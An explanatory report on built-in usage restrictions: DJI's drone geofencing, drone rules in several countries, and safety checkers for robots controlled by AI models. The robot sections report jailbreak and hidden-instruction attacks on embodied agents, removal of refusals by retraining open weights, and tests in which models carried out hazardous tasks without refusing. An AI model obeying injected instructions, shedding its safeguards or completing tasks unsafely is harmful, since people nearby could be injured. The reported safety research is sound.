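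DJI argued that Remote ID had made it much easier to catch offenders. A former member of a counter-drone team disputed this in Commercial UAV News, citing the technical limits of some Remote ID equipment and probably low compliance among older drones. American hobbyists can also fly a drone that weighs less than 250 grams without registering it or broadcasting its identity. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones in restricted areas* (2025) raised this problem, because DJI's geofencing used to cover those models. A hobbyist can now fly one beside a runway without being blocked by DJI's software or identified through Remote ID.

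DJI's remaining argument was that its own map didn't always match the FAA's. That was a good reason to replace the map, but DJI could have kept the blocks and based them on the FAA's published data. It replaced the map and removed the blocks in the same update, which helped pilots whom the old map had blocked by mistake but also let others fly where an accurate map would have rightly blocked them.

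If DJI had kept the blocks, they would still have caused a problem for pilots with official clearance, because the drones had no way to receive the FAA's approval. Solving it would have required a link between the FAA's approval system and the drone, and DJI's statements do not discuss building one.

Brendan Schulman, who had led the GEO project before leaving DJI, criticized the change. He wrote that there was substantial evidence that automatic geofencing with "a risk-based approach" had "contributed significantly to aviation safety". He expected the largest effect among pilots who knew little about airspace restrictions. His criticism is compatible with his 2015 view that strict geofencing was the wrong approach in most instances, because GEO kept strict blocks for the most sensitive places and the 2025 update removed those too.

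Some critics suspected that DJI was retaliating against a possible American sales ban. DJI denied this, and the timing supports its denial, since its European change had begun a year earlier. DJI said it had planned to release the American update months earlier but delayed it to make sure it worked. The company may also have wanted to save money, because a system that only warns pilots doesn't need the staff it kept on duty day and night to process unlock requests.

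### Was the system only educational?

DJI's claim that GEO had always been educational conflicts with the company's own guide for software developers, which says that a drone reaching a restricted or authorization zone hovers and "will not be able to advance using the controller sticks". A US government page for emergency services, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, refers to geofencing that "prohibits you flying in certain locations". It includes a template letter for agencies to send to DJI on their own letterhead, which they would not have needed if the software had only given advice.

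The former counter-drone specialist goes further than DJI, claiming that the zones "NEVER actually prevented" flights because pilots could get an unlock or defeat the block. But in the same article, the specialist recalls "dozens and dozens" of cases in which the team detected a DJI drone on the ground in restricted airspace. The pilot would keep switching the drone or its controller off and on, apparently trying to find out why the motors would not start, which gave the police time to find the pilot before the drone could take off.

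These cases are good evidence that the blocks delayed flights, although they are one person's recollection and nobody counted how many pilots eventually took off. They also suggest that the blocks did a poor job of informing pilots, since many seem not to have understood that they were in restricted airspace. A clear warning would have taught them more, but it would also have let them take off.

DJI's description is reasonable for its warning zones and partly fits the authorization zones, which pilots could unlock themselves. It doesn't fit the restricted zones, such as central Washington.

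### What American law requires

After DJI dropped its no-fly blocks, Representative Keith Self of Texas tried to bring some of them back. On 28 August 2025 he proposed an addition to the annual defence bill. The *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) would have required DJI drones to have technology that "prevents the unmanned aircraft system from approaching a military installation". The defence secretary would have decided how far away the drones had to stay.

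The amendment was a single sentence that named only DJI, so a pilot could have avoided the restriction by buying another brand. It contained no penalty, no exception for pilots with permission and no requirement for tamper protection. It also left unclear what would happen to drones DJI had already sold.

The amendment probably failed. *Drones and National Security* (Wakefield, Inman et al., 2026) describes drone provisions in the resulting act and in the following year's bills. None of those provisions requires a geofence, although the list is not exhaustive.

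Congress instead gave more agencies the power to stop drones in flight. The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the same defence legislation, lets state and local agencies jam or disable a drone that poses a credible threat. Their staff must first complete training, and the agencies must report each use within 48 hours. Unlike keeping a drone on the ground, stopping it in flight could make it fall on someone, and jamming could disrupt other radio signals.

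The FAA also relies on penalties. On match days during the 2026 football World Cup, it closed the airspace within three nautical miles (5.6 km) of American stadiums, up to 3,000 feet. Drone pilots who entered without permission risked fines of up to $100,000, confiscation of the drone and federal criminal charges. Officials seized eight drones at World Cup events on 16 June alone. These seizures show that some pilots ignored the closures or didn't know about them, but not how many others the penalties deterred.

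In May 2026 the FAA proposed letting prisons, power plants, amusement parks and other sensitive sites apply for year-round or seasonal flight restrictions, which would need renewal after at most five years. sUAS News' *No-Fly Zones for Drones* (2026) compares these to a "virtual no trespassing sign". A site's operator would have to show a safety or security need and have equipment to receive Remote ID signals. Commercial drones and some others could still cross most restricted areas if they broadcast Remote ID, passed through quickly and notified the site in advance. Other pilots could face civil or criminal penalties. sUAS News mentions no duties for drone makers.

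These restrictions would generally extend up to 400 feet and could not reach beyond the site's property line. A no-fly block needs a margin outside the boundary because the drone takes time to stop. A legal ban can do without that margin, but the site then has little time to react. If a prison is 200 m square, a drone flying at 15 m/s can get from the edge to the centre in about seven seconds. Guards would need to detect it before it crossed the line, but a smuggler is unlikely to broadcast Remote ID.

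The United States does require one embedded restriction. Under the FAA's Remote ID rule, published in January 2021, a drone with built-in Remote ID must test that equipment before each flight and must not be able to take off if the equipment isn't working. The maker also has to protect the equipment against tampering. The FAA does not require drones to block flights beside a runway.

The identification check is easier to build because the drone only has to test its own equipment and doesn't need a current map or a record of who has permission to fly. However, owners can also comply by adding a separate Remote ID module to an older drone, and the module doesn't have to prevent takeoff.

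### Europe requires a warning

EU Regulation 2019/945 sets technical requirements for drones sold in Europe. Drones in classes C1 to C3, which cover most camera drones up to 25 kg, must have "geo-awareness". The pilot must be able to load and update official data on restricted zones, and the drone must warn the pilot when it detects a possible breach or when its positioning system is not good enough for the function to work. A draft technical standard, ASD-STAN's *Aerospace series Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2023), describes how makers can show that they comply.

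The regulation allows no-fly blocks but does not require them. If a maker adds one, the block must not make the flight less safe, and the pilot must get clear information when it stops the drone from entering a zone. That information would have helped the American pilots who kept restarting their drones.

Warnings suit European zones because many of the zones allow some flights. A pilot may have permission, or the restriction may apply only above a certain height or to certain kinds of drone. The drone has no record of the pilot's permission, so a simple block would stop lawful flights too. A pilot can dismiss a mistaken warning in a moment but can lose a day's work to a mistaken block.

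Warnings do less to stop careless pilots. In the earlier invented example, a block near an airport prevented 95 of 100 dangerous flights, but also 495 harmless ones. Suppose the pilots of all 100 dangerous flights were careless, and a warning would persuade 60 of them to turn back without stopping any harmless flights. The block would then prevent 35 more dangerous flights than the warning, but also 495 more harmless ones. It is the better choice if a dangerous flight does more than about 14 times as much harm as a harmless one does good.

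Europe does require drones to enforce some limits that don't depend on a map. A class C0 drone, which weighs less than 250 grams, must be unable to fly faster than 19 m/s or climb more than 120 m above its take-off point. Its sensors can measure speed and height without data on local airspace. The height limit is only approximate, because a drone launched from a hilltop and flown out over the valley can be much more than 120 m above the ground.

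European rules also apply to pilots, who must respect the official zones. When flying in the EU's lowest-risk category with a drone that needs geo-awareness, they must keep the function switched on and up to date. An owner who disables the warnings and then flies the drone in that category therefore breaks the rules.

Most newly sold drones in that category had to meet the class requirements from January 2024, the same month DJI began replacing its European blocks. The EU's approach probably influenced DJI's timing. EU member states were also publishing the digital maps the function needs, so DJI could use those instead of maintaining its own.

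### India's "no permission, no take-off"

India took the opposite approach. Under requirements that took effect in December 2018, all but the smallest drones were supposed to stay on the ground until they received official permission for each flight.

The pilot applied through a government website, Digital Sky, and specified the place and time. If the authorities agreed, the website issued a digitally signed file stating the permitted area and period. The drone started its motors only if the signature was valid and its position and clock matched the file. It also recorded the flight in a signed log, which let the authorities check afterwards whether it had left the permitted area.

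Unlike DJI's system, this design sent official approval straight to the drone, so the pilot didn't have to apply to the maker as well. An Indian drone also wouldn't take off without a permission file, whereas a DJI drone with no boundary for a new wildfire would. But a pilot who had downloaded permission before the fire started might still be able to fly unless the drone checked again.

However, even a harmless flight over an empty field depended on a government website, and an outage could ground everyone who did not already have permission. Foreign makers also had to build a special version of their drones for one country.

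India largely abandoned the plan before it had much chance to work. The Drone Rules of August 2021 moved "no permission, no take-off" to a list of features the government could require later, along with geofencing and real-time tracking. Makers and owners would get at least six months to comply. The new rules also let pilots fly up to 400 feet without permission across most of the country, where blocking take-off until permission was granted would have made no sense.

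The government does not appear to have activated the requirement in the few years that followed, so India's experience provides little evidence about how well such a system stops unlawful flights. It does show that a government, like DJI, can decide that its own restriction interferes with too many lawful flights.

### China blocks drones it cannot identify

China's State Council and Central Military Commission issued the country's first dedicated drone regulations, *无人驾驶航空器飞行管理暂行条例* (2023), which took effect in January 2024. The regulations require owners to register and pilots to get approval before flying in restricted areas. Technical standards determine what makers must build into the drones.

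China's first compulsory standard for civil drones, GB 42590-2023, covers 17 areas, including "electronic fences", according to Xinhua's *China publishes first mandatory national standard for civil drone industry* (2023). *Research on the Standardization Development of Civil Drones* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a light or small drone detects a conflict with a restricted area, it must notify the pilot, give a warning or automatically carry out a planned manoeuvre. The standard therefore doesn't require a no-fly block.

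A maker can therefore comply with a warning alone, much as in Europe. If DJI has kept its no-fly blocks in China, it is not because this standard requires them.

Regulators brought most of the standard's main requirements forward from June 2024 to January and included electronic fences in a programme of product checks. Zhao and colleagues found that some makers did not understand the compulsory standards, and that some products had not gone through the required certification. Independent laboratories also lacked equipment and trained staff, so some drones may have reached customers without a working fence.

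Two newer standards, in force since 1 May 2026, do require blocks. One of them, GB 46761-2025, requires a new drone to be inoperable until its owner activates it, and again after deactivation, according to China Daily's *China announces two mandatory national standards for civil drones* (2025). Before activation, the owner registers under a real name and provides the drone's model, serial number and intended use. The drone or the maker's server then verifies this with the government's registration system.

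The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Registration and activation requirements for civil unmanned aircraft* (2025) exempts model aircraft and simple toys. To count as a toy, a drone must weigh less than 250 grams, stay below 30 m and have no camera, among other conditions. Most small camera drones therefore have to be registered, whereas American hobbyists can fly them anonymously.

Activation proves that someone registered the drone, but not who is flying it on a given day. A person who wants to stay anonymous could have someone else register it, as Russia's agents allegedly did with Starlink terminals.

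The second new standard, GB 46750-2025, covers identification during flight. A drone must transmit its identity, position and speed, and the controller's location. If the identification system fails before take-off, the drone must prevent take-off, Sixth Tone reports. If the system fails in the air, the drone must automatically hover, return or land.

ICAO's *Civil Unmanned Aircraft System Operational Identification Progress in China* (2026), a paper that China presented at an aviation meeting, describes how drones there transmit identifying information in two ways at once. They broadcast it unencrypted over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so ordinary phones nearby can receive it, and they also send it to the authorities over a network. American Remote ID uses only a local broadcast, which can't be received out of range. China's network connection lets regulators follow a flight from anywhere, but it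 leaves the pilot with less privacy.

Makers must also protect the identification system against tampering and make the drone store at least 120 flight hours of data, according to Chinascope's *China Announces Mandates of National Real-Name Registration and Identification of Civilian Drones* (2025). Owners cannot delete these records. China had 3.28 million registered drones in 2025, and civil drones flew 45.3 million hours that year, or about 14 hours per registered drone. At that rate, 120 hours covers more than eight years of flying. A delivery drone that flies four hours a day would reach 120 hours in a month.

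Anti-tampering protection matters more here than for a simple broadcast. If an owner could install firmware that always reported a working identification system, the drone would take off even with its transmitter switched off. This is a realistic problem because the altered firmware in Russia's military drones already disables their identification signal.

Owners of older drones have more time to comply with China's rules. They have 12 months from May 2026 to register, according to Caixin Global's *China to Require Real-Name Registration for All New Drones* (2025). Makers have the same period to upgrade existing models, and drones already sold must meet the identification standard by 1 May 2029. Owners can meet some of the requirements sooner by attaching an external module that weighs less than 35 grams. A 35-gram module would add 14% to the weight of a 249-gram drone. It could broadcast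 the drone's position, but it could not stop the drone from taking off without a connection to the flight controls.

More than 150 Chinese drone makers had complied with the identification standard by July 2026. The aviation security specialist Qiao Shanxun told Sixth Tone that the new requirements would put pressure on makers of cheap, toy-grade drones and help the industry's leaders. Large companies can spread the cost of the extra equipment and testing over more drones, so DJI may gain from the requirements while its competitors struggle.

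### Eight months for selling unlocked drones

In June 2026 a court in Shenzhen's Longgang district sentenced a man surnamed Hu to eight months in prison for removing flight limits from drones and selling them online. China's cyber police published the case in October in Xinhua's *网警侦破非法破解无人机案件，依法严惩“黑飞”幕后推手* (2026). The court ordered Hu to surrender the more than 20,000 yuan (roughly $2,800) he had made and fined him 5,000 yuan. Police recovered several of the drones, whose records showed repeated flights above the legal height.

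The court convicted Hu of illegally controlling a computer information system. This is a general hacking offence, so prosecutors did not need a special law against removing drone restrictions. The maximum sentence is three years, or seven in especially serious cases.

The pilot of an altered drone usually faces a much smaller penalty. The police can fine the pilot up to 500 yuan, about $70, for flying one in controlled airspace. In serious cases they must confiscate the drone and fine the pilot 1,000 to 10,000 yuan. The pilot can also face detention or prosecution if the flight breaks other laws.

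Punishing sellers more heavily makes sense because one person who can remove a restriction may supply many pilots who cannot. But the financial penalty in Hu's case was small. If he expected to keep 20,000 yuan if he avoided arrest and lose only the 5,000-yuan fine if caught, he could expect to profit unless the chance of arrest was above 80%. Any deterrent effect must therefore come mainly from the prison sentence.

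The case also does little about altered firmware that people can download for free. There may be no seller to arrest, and a pilot who installs it at home may go unnoticed unless they fly somewhere conspicuous.

### Comparing the rules and their results

The laws divide responsibility among makers, pilots and people who alter drones in different ways.

| | Maker | Pilot | Person who alters a drone |
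|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Must block take-off if built-in Remote ID fails, and protect it against tampering | Must get airspace clearance and broadcast Remote ID where required | May remove a geofence, but nobody may fly with required Remote ID disabled |
| European Union | Must provide zone warnings on classes C1 to C3 and limit the height of class C0 | Must respect zones and keep required warnings active | Breaks the rules by flying without required warnings |
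| India, 2021 rules | Must add permission checks or geofencing only if the government activates the requirement | Must get permission outside the unrestricted areas | Has no compulsory permission check to remove |
| China | Must provide zone warnings or automatic responses, block unactivated or unidentified drones, and prevent tampering | Must register and get approval for restricted areas | Can face prison under a hacking law |

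None of these laws requires every drone to block flights in forbidden places. India's 2018 requirements came closest. The American and Chinese rules both use blocks to support identification, so pilots still decide where to fly but are easier to punish for a bad decision.

There is little evidence on which approach works best. China had 2.1 million registered drones at the end of 2024, according to official data, and the 2025 figure was 56% higher. Some of that increase may come from better compliance, but the industry was also growing quickly. Sixth Tone reported in December 2025 that violations were still rising despite the 2024 regulations. It blamed limited public awareness, slow approval procedures and the wide availability of modification tools.

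Some Chinese pilots were also buying fake flight approvals online. India had planned for drones to verify a digital signature on the approval, which would let them reject forgeries. The new Chinese standards make the drone and its owner identifiable, but a police officer may still have to check whether the approval is genuine.

The 2026 standards are too recent for a fair test, and many older drones will not have to comply fully until 2029. A later fall in violations could also have other causes, such as more police checks or faster approvals.

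DJI's withdrawal offers a better opportunity to study the blocks' effect because it reached European countries at different times. DJI removed the blocks in Belgium in January 2024 and in Luxembourg in June, so researchers could compare drone flights near airports in the two countries during the months between. Both countries were under the same EU regulation, so the comparison would avoid one of the main differences between Europe and the United States. Researchers would need sensor records from before and after January, and enough flights in Luxembourg to distinguish a real change from chance.

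## Restrictions on robots run by AI models

A no-fly block checks a drone's position, and a personalized pistol checks for a fingerprint, a face or a ring. But when a household robot takes spoken orders, the danger of an action can depend on anything in the room. For example, carrying a pan to the table is harmless unless the pan is hot and a child is sitting in the way.

### From an instruction to a movement

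If a parent tells such a robot to bring the pan from the stove to the table, the robot needs a model that takes in camera images as well as words. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes how Google DeepMind divides the work between two models. A reasoning model observes the room, breaks the request into steps and tracks progress. For each step, it calls a vision-language-action model (VLA), which converts images and a short instruction into motor control.

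A VLA outputs a list of numbers. Seven are enough for a simple arm: three to move the gripper, three to turn it and one to open or close it. Google's early VLA, RT-2, divided the range of each number into 256 steps and output the chosen step as if it were a word, so a language model could produce movements the same way it produces sentences. If the gripper could move up to 5 cm either way, each step would be about 0.4 mm.

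The motor controller then calculates the joint angles that put the gripper in the right place. It measures each joint's angle many times a second and adjusts the motors' power to correct any error. This ordinary control software has no information about what the gripper is holding.

Some robots are controlled by a general-purpose model instead of a VLA. OpenAI released one such model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. Researchers soon found that, without special training, it could control a robot arm by using camera images and writing short programs that call the arm's functions. However, *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2026) cites a test by the chipmaker NVIDIA in which each call to Astra took about 285 times as long as a call to a VLA.

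### Three places to stop the pan

A restriction can sit in the model itself, in a separate checker that reviews the model's plans, or in the motor controller.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the parent's request contains nothing to refuse. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, call this kind of risk "environment-grounded". A model cannot recognize the danger from the instruction and general knowledge alone, but it can if it also has a view of the scene. It has to detect the lit burner and the child, and connect the two. It could then take another route or ask the parent to move the child. Refusing outright would be a false block, since the family still wants dinner. Trained refusals are also unreliable on their own, because people can often persuade a model to comply.

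A checker reviews the plan before the robot moves. The plan might be to grasp the pan, cross the middle of the kitchen and put the pan on the table. The checker's rule might be that the robot must never carry a hot object near a child. Engineers can write this in temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events:

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{carrying hot object}\wedge\text{near child})$$

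**G** means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". A program can test each step of the plan against the formula. The route through the middle of the kitchen fails, so the model has to propose another. But the program needs a description of the room that includes the child and lists the pan as hot. If the child crawls in after the check, the robot is following an approved plan that has become dangerous.

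The motor controller can limit speed and force, and stop the robot when a sensor detects someone too close. It doesn't need to recognize that something is hot or that someone is a child, so it can still help when the model and the checker have both missed the danger.

The stopping distance resembles a drone's margin at a geofence, except that the person moves too. Suppose the robot travels at 0.5 m/s and takes half a second to react and another half second to stop. It covers 0.25 m before braking and about 0.13 m while braking. Someone approaching at 1.6 m/s, a walking speed that safety engineers commonly assume, covers 1.6 m in that second. The robot must therefore start reacting when the person is about 2 m away. In a small kitchen, it would hardly ever move while anyone was there, even if it was carrying something harmless.

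Stopping can also be dangerous. A committee draft from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. If a two-legged robot cut its motors, it could fall on the child with the pan. It needs working motors and software to keep its balance after it stops.

Google uses several of these layers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes models that reason about safety before acting and trigger separate systems for tasks such as collision avoidance. The models can also stop the robot when a person enters its area, but Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". If the stop depends on the model noticing the person, it fails whenever the model misses them.

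### How well models recognize danger

Google DeepMind tests models' judgement with a benchmark called ASIMOV, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers could not stage real accidents, so they started with ordinary pictures of homes and offices. One model suggested a hazardous change, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and a second model edited the picture. The first model then wrote instructions that would be desirable or undesirable in the new scene. The researchers also drew questions from hospital injury reports, and people voted on the right answers for part of the test set.

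The process also produced rules, which the researchers assembled into "robot constitutions", lists in ordinary language that a model receives with each request. One rule required the robot to deal with fire hazards, and the model used it to reject an instruction to leave a kitchen with the stove on. Automatic amendments to the rules raised one constitution's agreement with human judgement from 68.7% to 80.6%. The best result for any constitution was 84.3%.

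*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to video and to the limits of a particular robot, such as how much weight it can lift. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, every leading model of 2025 violated such limits at least 30% of the time.

In July 2026, Google added a test of whether its reasoning model refuses unsafe actions and asks for human help when uncertain. Parada calls the model Google's safest for robotics so far. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises further safety improvements in a VLA released that November. But Google DeepMind (2026), in *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, tells users not to use the July model for safety-critical work, including work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. This arguably rules out using it in a kitchen with a hot pan and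 a child.

AI models have done worse in tests on moving robots than in tests that only ask them questions about danger. In September 2026 the research group Robocurve gave three models control of two-armed robots and asked them to do five deliberately hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model on one task. If the trials were evenly divided, each model attempted each task 20 times, so that model refused the task every time and the other 280 trials produced only two refusals.

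Sun and Zhang tested three OpenAI models on 36 tasks in a simulator. Seventeen were innocent requests that were dangerous in the circumstances, such as turning on a cooker under an empty pot. Eight were openly harmful requests, and the other 11 involved a harmful instruction hidden in material the model had to read, such as an email. No model refused or asked for confirmation in any recorded trial. Between 72% and 94% of the trials ended in an unsafe outcome.

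GPT-6 Astra reached an unsafe outcome more often when it reasoned for longer, in 26 of 36 trials at low effort and 33 of 35 at high effort. It never refused, so the difference came from how often it tried and failed. More reasoning made it better at completing the task, even when doing so was unsafe.

The same model had a much lower harm rate in tests by Zhu and colleagues, causing harm in 31 of 276 simulated runs (11%), even counting near misses such as carrying a knife over someone's hand. The two studies used different tasks, and Sun and Zhang also counted offensive drawings as unsafe. Each harm rate therefore applies to a particular set of tasks, and neither predicts what would happen in a family's kitchen.

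One of Zhu and colleagues' tasks resembles the pan example. The user has the robot move a pan onto a wooden board, then asks the robot to put it in their hands. The pan is being heated, so the robot has to use what it observed earlier. The stronger models rarely failed these memory tests, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 served a pear to someone who had just mentioned a pear allergy. Models did poorly at planning safe routes. For example, GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk straight over a power strip on the way to the right basket.

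### What a separate checker adds

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plans in two stages. First, a language model reads the safety rules and a map of nearby places and objects, and writes temporal-logic formulas for that setting. The model never receives the user's request, so the request can't influence the formulas. Then an ordinary program tests the robot's plan against the formulas, step by step. If the plan fails, RoboGuard replaces it with a safe one.

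The researchers proved that the second stage never approves a plan that violates the formulas. The proof doesn't cover the first stage, where the language model may write the wrong formula. For example, the model sometimes failed to identify a hammer as a potential weapon.

RoboGuard was tested on a wheeled robot against requests for seven kinds of harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit or hitting a person. Each request was worded ten ways and tried in three simulated settings, for 210 trials per type of attack. The most effective attack succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% of the time with it. Attackers who could see RoboGuard's internal state succeeded 5.2% of the time. RoboGuard still let all the safe tasks through.

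On a real robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful requests, though with so few trials a true failure rate of up to 8% is still plausible. In one trial, the robot was told to find and hit a person, and RoboGuard let it explore because the map showed nobody. Once the robot found someone, RoboGuard wrote a new formula and blocked the approach. It could respond the same way to a child crawling into the kitchen, if the robot sees the child in time.

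RoboGuard was less effective in an outside test. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six checkers in a household simulator with 300 harmful and 300 harmless instructions. Without a checker, 47.7% of the attacks ended in the intended harm. RoboGuard reduced this to 23.9%, a cut of about half, compared with a cut of 97.5% in its developers' own simulation. The setting probably explains part of the gap, because a household robot that can handle objects and switch on appliances has more ways to cause harm than one that mostly drives around.

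The checker that prevented the most harm, RoboSafe, brought the rate down to 5.8% but also stopped 91% of the harmless instructions. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of every 1,000 requests are malicious. At the measured rates, RoboSafe would prevent about four harmful outcomes but wrongly block 900 requests, so few families would keep it switched on. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, would prevent about three and wrongly block 27 if it read only the text of each request.

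*EMBGuard* (2026) describes a checker trained on 15,100 pairs of images and proposed actions. Wang and colleagues found that it missed 33% of attacks when it read only the instruction and 64% when it also received the camera image. They suspect that ordinary household scenery dilutes the warning signs in the text. However, these tests started from harmful instructions. The pan request is worded harmlessly, so a checker that reads only the instruction cannot catch it.

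Zhu and colleagues therefore use camera images at every stage of their checker, LEASH. It reviews the task before planning starts, each action before the robot performs it, and certain irreversible operations, such as opening the gripper, just before they happen. At each point, a small model produces a safety score between 0 and 1, and the robot proceeds only if the score is above a threshold. A higher threshold blocks more unsafe actions but also more safe ones, the same trade-off as in a fingerprint reader. The planning model also receives the safety rules, so the results measure the combined effect of the rules and the checks.

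| Model | Simulation, harm without LEASH | Simulation, harm with LEASH | Real arm, harm without LEASH | Real arm, harm with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 15.4% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 15.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 23.1% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
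| Grok 4.7 | Not tested | Not tested | 76.9% | 38.5% |

The simulation results are good evidence because each figure is based on 276 runs. The real arm had only 13 runs, and a model with a true harm rate of 21% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of completing all 13 without harm. LEASH's developers ran the tests themselves, and RoboGuard's results suggest that an outside test could find a smaller benefit.

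Checking with the small model added only about four seconds to a task that averaged 245 seconds, and half a cent to a cost of 79 cents. A general-purpose model took about 20 seconds per review, which was too slow.

With LEASH, four of the models safely completed 11 of the 13 real tasks. They never completed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol had rarely declined such tasks in simulation, but around real people they often didn't start, or lifted the arm and then gave up. A robot that behaves this way might keep the child safe by never carrying anything while the child is in the kitchen.

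Part of the harm caused by GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 came from a different problem, unstable movement. Both hit the tabletop in physical trials, and Grok also hit the camera on the arm's wrist. A checker can approve a sensible action that the arm then performs badly, so limits on force and speed in the motor controller are better suited to reducing that damage.

### When the owner has the weights

A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI keeps GPT-6 Astra's weights on its own servers. Other developers publish theirs, including the weights of robot models such as OpenVLA, so that anyone can download them, study them and adapt them to a new machine.

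A model's refusals are learned behaviour, so an owner who has the weights can reverse them by training the model further on examples of compliance, without having to find a flaw in the software. In 2023 Gade and colleagues undid most of the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

Robot owners also have legitimate reasons to retrain a model. Parada writes that Google's on-device VLA can adapt to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. The model runs on the robot, so it works without an internet connection, but the customer also has a copy of the weights. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) reports that access to the model is limited for now to a select group of trusted testers. A maker could also build robots that accept only signed weights, but that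 wouldn't stop anyone from running published weights on an ordinary computer connected to a different robot.

Researchers have tried to make refusals survive retraining. One approach simulates an owner's retraining during the original training and adjusts the weights so that the attempt fails. Tamirisa and colleagues reported in 2024 that their version withstood hundreds of steps of retraining. Later that year, Qi and colleagues found that small changes to the retraining could defeat such protections.

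Restrictions created by filtering the training data have lasted longer. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological threats before training, and the resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a request.

Filtering is suited to preventing harms that require rare knowledge, but most of the harm a household robot could do requires none. A robot that can hand someone a kitchen knife already has the movements it needs to injure them. Its developer can't filter out those movements without making the robot useless in a kitchen, so protection against a retrained model has to come from outside the weights. A checker or a force limit can provide some protection, but the robot's owner may be able to remove those too.

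### The promise not to arm robots

On 6 October 2022, six organizations published an open letter against arming general-purpose robots. Business Wire's *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) lists them as Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree. They wrote, "We will not weaponize our advanced-mobility general-purpose robots", as quoted in Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022). They also promised not to weaponize their software or help others arm robots.

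*Not Weaponizing Robots* (2022) adds that the companies would try to make sure customers didn't arm the robots either. The companies did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves. They also promised to explore technical features that could reduce the risk, which might have led to an embedded restriction, but the letter set no deadline or penalty.

The signatories differ in how they can enforce the promise. Boston Dynamics sells robots and can refuse a customer. Open Robotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* (2022) says the letter stated a policy the organization had always had. But Open Robotics is best known for ROS, free software that anyone can download and change. It can decline to arm robots itself, but it has no sale to refuse when someone else uses ROS on an armed robot.

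The best-known problems since then have involved customers and companies outside the pledge. In April 2024 the American company Throwflame began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower for $9,420, and reporters noticed that the robot closely resembled a Unitree model. The following month Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia, and observers noted that it also looked like Unitree's machines. Unitree has said it does not sell to the military.

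Both cases suggest that Unitree's promise had little effect on what happened after a sale. They don't prove that Unitree broke it, since customers can resell a robot or mount a weapon on it without asking. DJI has had the same difficulty controlling how its drones are used in Ukraine, on a much larger scale.

Armies can also buy from companies that never signed the pledge. The American company Ghost Robotics displayed a robot dog with a rifle a year before the pledge. By December 2022, Michigan Tech had added a note about a Chinese company's robot dog that carried a machine gun and could be dropped from a drone.

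### Laws and standards for robots

In 2023 Boston Dynamics also worked with the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts on a state bill that would have banned making, selling or operating robots with weapons attached, with exceptions for the military and for police bomb disposal. The legislature ended its 2023–24 session without passing it. Unlike New York's and California's plans for 3D printers, the bill concerned people's conduct and did not require the machines to detect or reject a weapon.

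Since 2018, federal law has forbidden civilians to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the FAA authorizes it. The law covers aircraft, so it does not apply to walking robots. In November 2022, a month after the pledge, San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, but they reversed the decision a week later after protests.

Safety standards mostly address accidents, but the 2025 standard for industrial robots includes one form of usage restriction. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, a key-operated switch can lock the robot in one operating mode, or access codes can restrict certain functions. This suits a factory where a supervisor holds the key, but a family whose robot follows spoken commands from anyone has no such supervisor. The standard also excludes military and law-enforcement robots (ISO, 2025).

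Standards for humanoid robots are still being developed. ISO's document on self-balancing robots was a committee draft in June 2026 and covers only industrial settings. Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* says that China's humanoid standards are already ahead of it, and that differences between the frameworks create separate routes to certification. A maker selling in several regions may have to meet more than one set of requirements. In the ASTM presentation *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather warns that existing standards overlook dynamic stability and untrained users.

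ISO is also updating its 12-year-old requirements for personal care robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026) reports that the proposed update covers hazard identification and risk assessment but includes no limits or test methods. A maker might have to document that its robot could burn a child, but there would be no standard test of how often the robot avoids doing so.

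### How far the comparison with drones and guns holds

A model can consider circumstances that a geofence does not check. Unlike DJI's firmware, a model could read a pilot's FAA approval and allow the flight. It could also explain a refusal. Fewer false blocks would give owners less reason to remove the restriction.

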